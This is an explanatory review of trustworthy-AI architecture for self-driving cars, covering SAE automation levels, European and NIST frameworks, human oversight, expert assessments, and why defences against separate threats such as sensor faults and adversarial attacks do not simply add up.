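# Trustworthy AI architecture for autonomous vehicles: robustness, safety guarantees and human oversight of the whole system

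## How a driving system works and what trusted-AI frameworks ask of it

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can steer, brake and respond to traffic for long stretches without a human driver. Engineers call the hardware and software that do all the driving while the system is on an automated driving system (ADS). Trials of automated cars began in the 1950s. In 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, became the first to offer the public taxi rides with nobody at the wheel, and driverless taxis now run in several American and Chinese cities. As of late 2025, no system could drive everywhere a person can.

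An autonomous vehicle can fail because rain obscures a camera's view, a computer crashes, an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign or sends false laser echoes to a sensor, or the person who should take over is asleep. Researchers have mostly studied these threats one at a time and tested a separate defence against each. Public bodies have published frameworks for trustworthy AI, which list requirements that any AI system should meet before people rely on it. Judging the defences or the frameworks requires some idea of how the parts of a driving system depend on one another.

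### One pedestrian, five layers

*Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a policy brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), treats a self-driving car as a set of interrelated AI systems. It sorts them into five layers: localisation, scene understanding, path planning, control and user interaction. Suppose a car is travelling along a city street at 50 km/h and a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead.

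Localisation software works out where the car is by matching sensor readings against a stored map and combining the result with satellite positioning and wheel speeds. The map records where the kerb is, so a position error of a metre can make the system place a pedestrian on the pavement when they are on the road.

Scene understanding covers everything around the car that moves or might move. Cameras supply images, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. A neural network trained on labelled examples picks out objects in each frame, such as a pedestrian. Tracking software links these detections to work out the pedestrian's path, speed and direction. A prediction model then estimates what the pedestrian might do in the next few seconds, such as keep walking or stop at the edge of the lane.

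The path planner then computes a trajectory, a list of positions for the car, each with a time. It compares candidates, such as braking in lane or moving around the pedestrian, and rejects those that pass too close to anyone. Control software converts the chosen trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle, and corrects many times a second for slope, load and a wet surface. The remaining layer, user interaction, consists of the displays, sounds and lights that inform people inside and outside the car. The JRC brief calls for mutual awareness between the vehicle and the people around it. It also notes the risk of abuse by people who know that the car will always stop.

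A small delay in any layer can determine whether the car stops in time. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres every second. If half a second passes between the pedestrian's step off the kerb and the first braking, the car travels 7 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, a firm stop on a dry road, takes another 16 metres (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). The car therefore stops after 23 metres, 7 metres short of the pedestrian. With another half-second of delay it needs 30 metres and reaches the pedestrian. That extra delay can build up in any part of the system, such as a detector that needs a few more frames, a prediction model that assigns a higher probability to the pedestrian stopping at the edge, a planner waiting for its next cycle, or slow brakes. Each part might still meet its own specification. Engineers therefore distinguish component-level results,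 which they measure on one part such as the detector, from system-level results, which concern the behaviour of the whole vehicle.

### Modules or a single network

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, describe a modular chain of this kind as the prevailing design, though they divide it slightly differently, into sensing, perception, planning, control and actuation. The design is practical because the fixed interfaces between modules let engineers check one module against its specification, and later replace it, without rechecking the entire vehicle.

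Ullrich and colleagues illustrate one limit of the approach with two street scenes. On a highway with a traffic jam in the right-hand lane, the sensors detect a stretch of empty road ahead. On a city street they detect a similar stretch, but there is a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other, and lessons have just ended. The empty space has much the same geometry in both scenes. Recognizing that children may run out between the parked cars, and that even the legal speed limit may be too fast, requires understanding the situation, including whether it is a weekday or a holiday. Ullrich and colleagues judged that human drivers were still better at combining such information.

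The other limit is that prediction and planning depend on each other. A planner needs a prediction of what the pedestrian will do, but what the pedestrian does depends partly on what the car does. If the prediction model assumes that the car will keep its speed, it may forecast that the pedestrian will wait, and the planner may then keep the speed because of that forecast. Ullrich and colleagues report that systems that condition their predictions on the car's own plan tend to drive more aggressively, while systems that leave the plan out are more reactive. Designers are now coupling prediction and planning more closely to avoid both extremes. Closer coupling reduces what a module-by-module check can establish, because every value passed between modules may be permissible while the loop as a whole produces bad behaviour.

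Some developers replace most of the chain with a single learned model that takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory. The argument for this design is that hand-written interfaces discard information. For example, a detector that reduces a pedestrian to a box with a velocity loses the turn of the head that would have warned a human driver. But a single network gives engineers no intermediate results to inspect, and Ullrich and colleagues hold that this worsens existing concerns about safety and explainability. Under either design, they see two ways to use AI safely at high levels of automation. Either the AI component never errs, or another component detects its errors and intervenes before they cause harm. Nobody can guarantee that a neural network will never err on open roads, so safety depends heavily on detecting its errors and intervening in time.

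### What the human must do

Car makers sell very different products under similar names. The usual way to tell them apart is the scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International. The scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and classifies systems by how they divide the work between the person and the machine. The term automated driving system (ADS) applies only from Level 3 upwards.

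| Level | Name | What the human must do while the feature is on | Who responds to a failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drive; the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency | Driver | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Either steer or manage speed, and supervise the feature that does the other | Driver | Adaptive cruise control |
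| 2 | Partial driving automation | Watch the road throughout and correct the feature at once | Driver | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Stay ready, and take over when the system issues a request or the vehicle evidently fails | The person, after a request | Mercedes-Benz's traffic-jam system, on offer until January 2026 |
| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing, within the conditions the system is built for | The system | Waymo's taxis |
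| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing, on any road a typical driver could manage | The system | None as of late 2025 |

The important step for oversight is from Level 2 to Level 3. A Level 2 driver has to monitor the driving, while a Level 3 user only has to be receptive, which SAE International compares to noticing a fire alarm without having watched it. After a request to intervene, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds so that the person can take over. The car in the example above stops 2.8 seconds after the pedestrian steps out, which is too soon for a handover. A Level 3 system therefore has to deal with the pedestrian by itself, while at Level 2 that is still the driver's job.

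Authority also shifts with the level of automation. Up to Level 3, the system disengages as soon as the user requests it. At Levels 4 and 5, it may delay a requested disengagement, and the designers may rule out human takeover entirely to reduce the risk of a crash. People elsewhere can still be involved through remote assistance or remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives advice or permission while the vehicle keeps driving. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and clears the car to proceed. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes.

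A feature's SAE level reflects what its manufacturer intends it to do. According to SAE International, no set of tests can establish the level, and poor performance does not change it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still, by definition, responsible for taking over, and a Level 4 prototype with a test driver on board is still Level 4. The level therefore specifies whether the user or the system is supposed to act when something goes wrong, but it is not evidence that either will.

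A level also means little without the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the manufacturer has designed the system. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle restricted to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, and they are far easier to build than a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather. The feature works as designed only while all these conditions hold, and systems at Levels 3 and 4 have to enforce their own limits, which can require judgement. For example, a highway system that needs visible lane markings may rely on its map and the car in front where the markings are faded for a short stretch, and issue a request to intervene only if they stay faint for longer.

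When a trip cannot safely continue, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the chance of a crash. At Level 3, the human may have to bring this about. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must do so without human help, for example by switching to a backup power supply and pulling over. SAE International accepts a range of outcomes, from a stop on the hard shoulder to a stop in the current lane, so "minimal" is relative to what the failure still allows. If the failure disables the automated driving system itself, the last resort is a separate vehicle function that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path, provided the same fault has not disabled that function too.

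### The European requirements

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission had set up, published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group derived seven requirements from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability). The first requirement is human agency and oversight, and the second is technical robustness and safety. The other five are privacy and proper data handling, transparency, fair treatment of different groups of people, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability.

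The guidelines are voluntary and cover AI of every kind, from recruitment software to medical devices. For a vehicle the first two matter most, but the others also affect safety in some cases. Transparency includes recording data, without which investigators cannot reconstruct a crash. A detector that misses children more often than adults is both unfair and unsafe.

A year later the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) turned the requirements into questions that developers can use to assess their own systems. It divides the requirement for human agency and oversight into two parts. Human agency and autonomy concerns people's ability to make informed choices about a system and act on them. A driver who mistakes a Level 2 feature for a Level 4 one lacks agency in this sense, even with the controls within reach. Human oversight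 means that people monitor the system and can intervene, and the questions on oversight cover training for overseers and a procedure for safely aborting an operation.

Technical robustness and safety has four parts. Resilience to attack and security covers deliberate attempts to make the system fail. General safety covers the harm that faults and misuse could cause, and how developers identify and measure those risks. Accuracy is how often the system's outputs are right, and what counts as right differs between a detector and a planner. The fourth part is reliability, fall-back plans and reproducibility. The system should behave consistently, testers should be able to repeat a result, and the system should have a safe fall-back for when it cannot cope, which in a car is the minimal risk condition.

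Human oversight is hard to apply to a vehicle designed to operate without a driver. The 2019 guidelines distinguish three forms of oversight. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The expert group thought this neither possible nor desirable in many cases, and a planner that revises its trajectory several times a second is clearly one of them. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. Human-in-command means that people can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. A taxi operator exercises this last form when it keeps its fleet off the road in a snowstorm.

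In *Trustworthy AI on the Road* (2026), the legal scholar Vellinga asks whether human oversight contradicts the idea of an automated vehicle. The expert group had accepted that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. Vellinga infers that oversight during development might be enough. That is a fair reading of the guidelines, and it works for the pedestrian case, where nobody could intervene in time. It works less well when a car is stuck across a junction, because then there is time to intervene and someone must have the means to do so. German law provides for this by requiring driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervision", a person who can deactivate the vehicle or clear it to carry out a manoeuvre.

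### The American counterpart

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is also voluntary, and its characteristics of trustworthy AI overlap heavily with the European ones: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Human oversight comes first in the European requirements but is not on NIST's list, so a car maker that followed only that list could overlook the person at the wheel or in the remote operations room. NIST includes oversight among the duties of the organisation that builds or runs the system, under four continuing activities named govern, map, measure and manage. The American framework places more emphasis than the European one on assigning responsibilities within an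 organisation and on repeating the work as the system changes.

NIST also warns that handling the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, because they trade off against each other. A vehicle manufacturer could go through the European assessment list heading by heading and show a detector that resists altered signs, a planner with an excellent record in simulation, a tested procedure for pulling over and a well-trained remote staff, but all of this evidence would be about individual components. The pedestrian's safety depends on how these parts behave together within about three seconds, possibly when one of them has already failed. It is still unsettled whether meeting each requirement part by part makes a vehicle trustworthy.

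## What experts found when they applied the frameworks to vehicles

In *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, written for the JRC, Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021) worked out what the seven general European requirements mean for vehicles. They knew of no earlier attempt to do this for all seven. They divided the European assessment list into 70 criteria, 11 of them on human agency and oversight and 22 on technical robustness and safety, and reviewed the research on each.

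### Rating the criteria

Two researchers rated each criterion as critical in the short term, important in the medium term, or likely to have an impact in the long term. This scale combines importance with urgency, so it has no obvious rating for a criterion that is vital but not yet urgent. The researchers discuss maturity, meaning how far the science and technology had got, mainly in their written analysis. Seven European Commission staff reviewed the report, but the ratings are the two researchers' judgement, and another pair might have ranked the criteria differently. The ratings are useful as a list of priorities, but they don't show whether any particular car meets the criteria.

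Fernández Llorca and Gómez also rated the vehicles themselves on the standard technology readiness scale, where 1 is a basic idea and 9 is a product proven in operation. They gave Level 4 systems a range of 4 to 7. Such ratings become outdated quickly, since Level 4 taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities.

Fernández Llorca and Gómez faced a harder decision about whether to assess the trustworthiness of each of the car's five layers or of the whole vehicle. They chose the whole vehicle, partly because a single assessment is less thorough than five and therefore more feasible. They also thought it was the better way to cover every criterion on the list, though they conceded that it gives less attention to the particular problems of each layer. They saw no clear way to deal with the layers' dependence on one another under either approach, and in their conclusions they suggested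 that working on one requirement at a time, or on a few, might be a more suitable first step. Their report does not contain a procedure for assessing a whole vehicle.

Fernández Llorca and Gómez's discussion of pedestrian detection supports the whole-vehicle view better than their stated reasons do. A detector typically outputs a probability that an object is a pedestrian, and engineers choose the threshold at which the car reacts. A threshold low enough to detect nearly all pedestrians also makes the car brake often without cause, which irritates users and can lead to rear-end collisions. Raising it makes needless braking rare, but the car then misses a considerable share of pedestrians. Fernández Llorca and Gómez call the choice a policy decision as well as a technical one. It also depends on the rest of the car, because a missed pedestrian is in less danger if another sensor or an attentive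 driver is likely to notice them in time.

### The feeling of control

Under the heading of human agency, Fernández Llorca and Gómez mostly discuss the sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. This differs slightly from the informed choice that the European guidelines ask for. They link a poorly adjusted sense of agency to both disuse and misuse of automated cars. People with a strong wish to control the driving are less inclined to use an automated car at all. Misuse occurs when a driver at Levels 1 to 3 relies too heavily on the system, disengages from the driving and then struggles to resume control.

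Several experiments they cite found that the sense of agency falls as automation increases. A Level 4 passenger should therefore feel less agency than a driver supervising a Level 2 feature, especially in a shuttle with no steering wheel or pedals. They see the designer's task as calibrating this feeling to prevent both disuse and misuse, mainly through displays, controls and explanations of what the car is doing.

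This is difficult partly because the feeling is hard to measure. Researchers usually rely on questionnaires, in which people judge their own experience afterwards. Researchers can also measure it indirectly. People perceive a stimulus as weaker when they caused it themselves, but researchers cannot easily use this effect during a continuous activity. People also perceive the time between an action and its result as shorter when they feel responsible for the result, but this measure is noisy.

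Road users outside the car also have a sense of agency. At a crossing, a pedestrian and a human driver settle who goes first partly by looking at each other. Fernández Llorca and Gómez left open how a driverless car could produce the same effect. They mention placebo buttons at pedestrian crossings as a precedent. These buttons do not affect the lights, but pressing them gives people a feeling of control, which discourages them from crossing at the wrong moment.

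The example points to a weakness in treating agency as a feeling. A placebo button increases people's sense of agency without giving them more control, and it probably works only while they are misinformed. That is hard to reconcile with informed choice, or with the principle, which Fernández Llorca and Gómez adopt elsewhere in the report, that the AI in a car should not deceive people. They do warn that the experience of agency can differ greatly from the facts. A car maker could therefore improve its questionnaire scores without giving passengers or pedestrians more agency in the guidelines' sense.

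### Oversight when nobody is driving

For human oversight, Fernández Llorca and Gómez took three categories from research on human-machine interaction. The names resemble those in the European guidelines, but the definitions differ. A human in the loop gives commands, and the system waits for them before continuing. A human on the loop monitors a system that can do the task alone, and can intervene if it fails. A human out of the loop takes no part in the decisions. For each SAE level, the table shows which of these categories they assigned and who they consider responsible for the driving.

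| SAE level | Person's role | Place in the decision loop | Responsibility for the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Drives the car | Full |
| 1–2 | Assisted driver | In the loop | Full |
| 3 | Backup driver | On the loop | Shared |
| 4–5 | Passenger | Out of the loop | None |

The experts were uneasy about Level 3. They argued that a backup driver who must respond to failures in time has to pay attention almost permanently, even though in theory the driver can read or work. They described the level as a perhaps necessary but undesirable step towards higher automation. Where a driver remains involved, they wanted the car to monitor whether the driver's hands, eyes and mind are on the task, and the driver to understand what the car can currently do. A continuous display of the car's map, planned path and detected objects helps the driver understand this but is a poor guide for someone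 who has to take over quickly, so they suggested adding a simple indicator of the system's confidence. They also recommended minimum training standards for drivers.

The table covers only the people inside the vehicle. Read literally, its bottom row leaves nothing of the oversight requirement at Levels 4 and 5, but the table omits remote assistants and the human-in-command oversight that a taxi company exercises over its fleet. Fernández Llorca and Gómez do include road users outside the car, arguing that a pedestrian who steps out and makes the car brake has intervened in its decisions and so is in effect on the loop. This stretches the idea of oversight a good deal, since the pedestrian influences the car without monitoring it or having any duty to do so.

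The passenger, meanwhile, keeps some control over the trip. Fernández Llorca and Gómez list these possibilities:

- choosing the destination
- changing the route
- asking the car to stop as soon as possible
- asking it to overtake, or not to
- asking it to wait longer at a junction
- asking it to go faster or slower

In 2021 there was no clear protocol for how passengers should exercise such control. The request to stop matters most for safety, and the assessment list's criteria include a stop button, but on a motorway the car still has to find a place to stop. A passenger with all six controls could end a trip that was going wrong over several minutes, but none of the controls would help if a pedestrian stepped out 30 metres ahead.

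### A trial of the assessment list

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied the list to SMIRK, an open-source research prototype that brakes for pedestrians. They imagined a parts supplier, "Company X", developing it for a large car maker. When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, the system passes a camera image to a neural network and brakes if the network finds a pedestrian. A safety cage rejects images that look too unlike the network's training data, and SMIRK then asks the driver to take over. Borg and colleagues classed the system as Level 2, although SAE International puts momentary emergency braking at Level 0.

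Two of the eight authors drafted answers to the list, two more helped them revise the answers from an ethical perspective, and the other four checked the result from an industry perspective. They found most of the list applicable, including every question on robustness and safety. They set aside all the questions on society and the environment as too broad for a supplier of driver assistance. They also set aside those on whether users might mistake the system for a person or grow attached to it. They dropped the questions on informing users and on accessibility because SMIRK sends its output to the rest of the car and the car maker designs the dashboard.

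A supplier can defend each of these omissions, but a modern car may contain dozens of assistance systems. If every supplier leaves questions about the driver to the car maker, the car maker is responsible for a combination of systems that no supplier has assessed. Borg and colleagues concluded that suppliers and car makers would have to work out together how to inform a driver who is using many such systems and how to prevent over-reliance on them.

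Oversight of SMIRK also moved away from the driver. The system brakes without requiring approval and has no procedure for aborting a decision, so Borg and colleagues focused on training Company X's engineers. What those engineers could learn depended on the version. The two early versions had no network connection and could not detect their own mistakes. A later version would upload its images, radar data and decisions for analysis. The most advanced version would also learn from missed pedestrians by comparing its output with the driver's braking, but it could learn from needless braking only if the driver reported it, perhaps with a button.

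Borg and colleagues described this arrangement as human-on-the-loop, while Fernández Llorca and Gómez, applying the same requirement in the same year, described Level 2 systems as human-in-the-loop. They defined the terms differently. In the European guidelines, which Borg and colleagues followed, being on the loop includes intervening during a system's design, which engineers can do for any product.

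Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK could comply with the list, and that suitable safety and security certification would be enough. Their fall-back plan is to hand over to the driver when the safety cage rejects an image. The camera image goes to the network only when a collision is less than four seconds away, so the driver would have less than four seconds to understand the request and brake. The list requires a tested fall-back plan, and they left the testing to the certification process. A compliant answer can therefore leave open whether drivers can respond in time, which experiments on human supervision would have to test.

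Their hazard analysis also depends on the driver. They judged unnecessary braking to be SMIRK's main hazard because a human can brake if the system misses a pedestrian. That reasoning fails in a driverless car, where the same detector would need a different threshold and backup.

The two assessments also conflict over the most advanced version of SMIRK, which would retrain its network on the vehicle every night and run automated tests on the result. Fernández Llorca and Gómez held that AI components should not keep learning during operation. They also held that approval authorities should consider retesting after any substantial update, which with nightly retraining would mean considering it daily for each car.

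The company was imaginary, and all the assessors had taken part in SMIRK project workshops. The trial is therefore better evidence about the list's usability than about SMIRK. Its recommendations for improving the list are sensible: separate versions for design, development and operation, questions adapted to each industry, and fewer overlaps between the headings.

### Attacks, safe stops and audits

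On attack resilience, Fernández Llorca and Gómez sort the threats by where the attacker gets in. External attacks work through the sensors, the radio links to other vehicles and roadside equipment, or physical objects such as altered signs. They corrupt localisation or scene understanding first, and the planner then acts on false information. Internal attackers gain access to the car's own networks or control computers, by cable or wirelessly, and can affect every layer. No single defence covers both routes, so they recommend a mixture that engineers keep up to date, including encryption, intrusion detection, redundant sensors and designs that keep working after a fault.

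They also accept that some attacks will succeed. Under the definition they adopt, a resilient vehicle adjusts before, during or after a disturbance so that it can continue its required operations. They suggest preparing users to react to a successful attack. This is reasonable advice for a driver, but it is of little use to a passenger in a shuttle without pedals.

In a joint 2021 report, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) and the JRC similarly called for an end-to-end approach to the security of AI in vehicles. Fernández Llorca and Gómez summarise its countermeasures as redundant sensors and hardware, training networks to withstand manipulated inputs, and authentication between vehicles and roadside equipment. These are still separate measures, and listing them does not show that they work together.

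Fall-back was among the least developed areas. SAE International does not define how safe a minimal risk condition has to be, and Fernández Llorca and Gómez doubted that anyone could set an absolute minimum. They found very little research on strategies for reaching such a condition, and methods for testing those strategies were at an early stage. Safety tests in general also lacked scenarios for human agency and oversight, and they could not reproduce real human behaviour in critical or rare situations. Fernández Llorca and Gómez wanted tests to include requests to intervene, interactions with people outside the car, and cyberattacks. Expert judgement is strongest at finding gaps like these, because specialists can notice that a test is missing, though they cannot tell from the literature whether a given car would pass it.

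Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) examined testing with a larger group in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*. Twenty-one academics from different disciplines met in an online workshop, where each introduced a topic and answered questions on it. A smaller group then studied cybersecurity, transparency, robustness and fairness in more depth. In the published version, Fernández Llorca and co-authors (2025) acknowledge that the experts' opinions may be subjective and that the study collected no data of its own. They also left out human agency and oversight. Agreement between this study and the 2021 report is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent studies would be, because Fernández Llorca and Gómez worked on both.

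The group contributed a useful four-step scale for how close an attack has come to real traffic. At step 1, researchers have fooled a type of algorithm on a task unrelated to driving. At step 2, the task is relevant, such as reading traffic signs. Step 3 requires a test on a vehicle or similar test bed, and step 4 requires a reported case on the road. The group selected five attacks that manipulate a running system's inputs, and four of them had reached only step 2. Of six examples in which the attacker corrupts the training data, five had also reached only step 2, and the sixth had been tried on a small test vehicle. The road incidents on the group's list were probably accidents. The group therefore saw a large gap between academic work and realistic models of what attackers would do.

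Their evidence on ordinary robustness is equally limited to components. In one example, shifting the observed movements of road users by less than 5 centimetres caused a prediction model to forecast a collision it had not forecast before. The effect on a car would depend on how the planner used the forecast. Conventional track tests can miss such weaknesses because they use standard dummies, and a manufacturer could tune a system to recognise the dummies without making it reliable at recognising pedestrians with other clothes and builds.

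Fernández Llorca and colleagues therefore proposed security audits by independent specialists with full access to the AI models. The auditors would keep their tests secret so that developers could not train a model to pass them, and would repeat the audit after significant updates. They would test both the model and its defences inside the larger system, because auditing each AI component does not guarantee an accurate picture of the whole system's vulnerabilities. The group found little research on auditing several AI components together and described two options. Auditors can test each model alone and then in progressively larger combinations, which makes faults easier to trace but takes many rounds of testing. Alternatively, they can test the complete system from the start and examine components only when it fails, which captures interactions between components but can miss a weak one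 that the chosen scenarios do not stress.

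## Why defences against separate threats do not add up

Auditors cannot assess a whole car by testing each part alone and combining the results, because defences against separate threats do not add up. A single-threat defence, which engineers design and test against one kind of attack or failure, covers only part of what can go wrong. It can also fail at the same time as other defences or weaken them, and an attacker who knows about it can work around it.

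### Where hazards come from

Hazards on the road have at least five origins. A part can break, such as a computer or a brake line. The design can be inadequate even though nothing is broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that hit the back of an articulated bus because its tracking software followed the front half and ignored the rear. Someone can attack the vehicle. A user can misuse it, for example by switching on a motorway feature on a road with cross traffic. Finally, the operation that supports the vehicle can fail. In another case from the paper, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and a group of robotaxis came to a standstill on a street unrelated to the event.

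A defence against a hazard of one origin usually does nothing about the others, as these examples illustrate.

| Origin of the hazard | A possible defence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A second computer that takes over when the first crashes | Both computers run the same detector and miss the same pedestrian |
| Inadequate design | Retraining the detector on scenes it got wrong | An attacker sends false echoes to the lidar |
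| Attack | Authenticated messages between vehicles | The network is overloaded and no message arrives |
| Misuse | A camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road | A sensor fails too late for even an attentive driver to react |
| Failed support | A second mobile network for remote assistance | The car does not recognise that it needs help |

Engineers treat faults and inadequate design as complementary problems, with a separate standard for each. According to Koopman and Widen, the car industry tends to list the hazards, reduce each one until it no longer poses an unreasonable risk by itself, and then consider the vehicle safe. They point out that the standard for faults does not explicitly require anyone to examine how unrelated hazards interact or to work out the total risk.

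A defence against one hazard can make another worse. A robotaxi that stops in its lane when unsure what to do is less likely to hit something, but it may block a fire engine. Machine-learning defences have similar side effects. In their survey *SoK* (2023), Duddu, Szyller and Asokan found that a defence against one risk may make a model more or less susceptible to others. *Amulet* (2025), which presents software for studying these interactions, gives the example of adversarial training. Developers train a network on deliberately altered inputs so that it learns to resist them, but this can make the network less fair, which in a pedestrian detector is also a safety problem.

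### Three calculations

Suppose a car has ten defences against ten different threats, and each defence stops its threat 99% of the time. If the car meets each threat once and the defences fail independently, the chance that all ten hold is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so at least one threat gets through in nearly one case in ten. The chance would be even lower, at exactly 90%, if no two defences ever failed together. To bring the overall figure back to 99%, each defence would have to hold 99.9% of the time.

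The calculation also assumes that threats arrive by chance, whereas an attacker can choose one. If nine of the defences hold 99% of the time and the tenth only 80%, an attacker who knows this will use the threat that the tenth is meant to stop, and will succeed one time in five. Improving the other nine would not reduce that success rate.

The second calculation concerns two sensors that monitor for the same obstacle. Each misses a real obstacle once in 1,000 cases and reports a phantom once in 1,000 cases when the road is clear. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports something, it misses an obstacle only when both sensors do, which happens once in a million cases, but it brakes for about two phantoms per 1,000 cases. If it brakes only when both sensors report something, it brakes for one phantom in a million cases but misses about two obstacles per 1,000. Under either rule, adding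 the second sensor greatly reduces one kind of error and doubles the other.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes majority voting among three subsystems that use different technologies. With the same error rates and completely independent errors, at least two of the three sensors would miss the same obstacle in about three cases per million, and would report the same phantom obstacle equally rarely.

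All these sensor figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that makes the other sensor miss the obstacle too. Both sensors then miss it in 0.05 × 0.001 of cases, or 50 per million, plus about one per million by coincidence. Joint misses are about fifty times as frequent as they would be if the sensors failed independently. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several supposedly independent parts together.

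Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated*, give the general formula for joint failure. If two subsystems each fail with a small probability p, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, both fail with a probability of about ρp + p². When p is much smaller than ρ, the first term dominates. Making each subsystem ten times more reliable then makes the pair only about ten times more reliable, rather than the hundred times expected if failures were independent. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the probability of joint failure by a larger factor as the subsystems improve. With a correlation of 5% and p = 0.0001, that factor is about 500.

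### Where common causes come from

Some pairs of sensors fail for different reasons, as when low sun blinds a camera but radar continues to measure distances. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists faults where this difference does not help. Software can freeze or delay the data before the car combines the readings, and a calibration fault can shift the positions of objects while every sensor still appears healthy. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) argues that even sensors with overlapping views may not be able to replace one another, because designers often build a system that needs all of them to interpret the scene.

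Engineers can often remove shared causes of hardware and software faults by separating the parts, but shared causes of inadequate performance are harder to remove. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), using sensors with different physical principles can reduce these shared influences but not eliminate them.

The 2017 voting proposal allows for some dependence by assuming that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as they would if their failures were independent, where c is a constant. This is justified by the tendency of different sensors to make different mistakes in the same conditions. In fog, for example, a camera may miss an object while lidar reports one that isn't there, so they do not both miss the object. If the assumption holds, developers could demonstrate an error rate of one in a billion with about 100,000 examples for each subsystem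 instead of a billion for the whole system.

This argument is plausible for fog, but it requires c to stay small as the sensors improve, and c does not stay small if 5% of misses always have a common cause. In that case, for two sensors to miss the same obstacle only once in a billion cases, each could miss it only about once in 50 million, compared with about once in 32,000 if their misses were independent. Developers also cannot easily check that the correlation is low enough. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that proving this would take roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly, which removes the expected reduction in testing.

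In their experiments with pairs of image classifiers, errors had a correlation of about 0.6 even when the two networks had separate training data, different architectures and different starting weights. At that correlation, if each network missed one case in 1,000, adding a second network would prevent only about 40% of the misses. A special training method could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Showing the networks an object from different directions helped more, but their errors were still far from independent. The networks were small, they classified digits, letters and tiny photographs, and many were wrong far more often than once in 1,000. The experiments don't establish the correlation between a real camera and a real radar, but they are good evidence that developers should not assume two networks fail independently merely because they were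 trained separately.

### When one kind of robustness costs another

Defences can also conflict inside a single network. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for a simple two-class classification task. The classifier has one strong clue, which usually points to the right class, and many weak clues that each favour the right class only slightly but are reliable together.

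The attacker can change every clue by a tiny amount (a spread-out attack) or change a few clues by a large amount (a concentrated attack). On a photograph of a stop sign, the first would be roughly like a faint pattern over the whole image, and the second like a sticker.

A classifier that relies on the strong clue resists the spread-out attack, because a tiny change cannot reverse that clue. A concentrated attack can reverse it. A classifier that adds up the weak clues resists the concentrated attack, because altering a few of them hardly affects the total, but the spread-out attack defeats it by pushing every weak clue slightly the wrong way. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for suitable attack strengths, any classifier in this setting has an average error rate of at least one half over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They proved a nearly identical result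 for spread-out changes and small rotations or shifts of an image.

Real images are more complicated than this model, and Tramèr and Boneh did not treat the proof as evidence that the conflict is inevitable in practice. In their experiments, the conflict was milder but still present. On a standard set of small photographs, a network trained only against spread-out changes classified 71.0% correctly when attacked with such changes. When the attacker could choose either kind of change for each photograph, the figure fell to 16.4%. Training against both kinds raised it to 61.1%, but without the conflict a single network could have reached 66.2%.

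Resisting each kind of change separately also did not always protect a network against a combination of them. A network trained against both spread-out changes and rotations classified 65.7% of the photographs correctly when the attacker could use only one of them. When the attacker blended a weaker version of each, accuracy fell to 56.0%.

Tramèr and Boneh warn that combining two networks, each specialised against one attack, may protect against neither. Each attack fools one of the networks, and the system may be unable to tell which answer to trust. In their test, however, rotated photographs had black areas at the edges, so software could recognise them and pass them to the right specialist. This works only if the system can identify the attack, and attackers have good reason to disguise it.

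### Attackers who know the defence

Attackers adapt to a defence, unlike rain or worn parts. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. The attacker is limited only by the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can know and do. In a test against known attacks, the designers can study the attacks first and adjust the defence until it stops them, so a high score may show only that they fitted the defence to those attacks.

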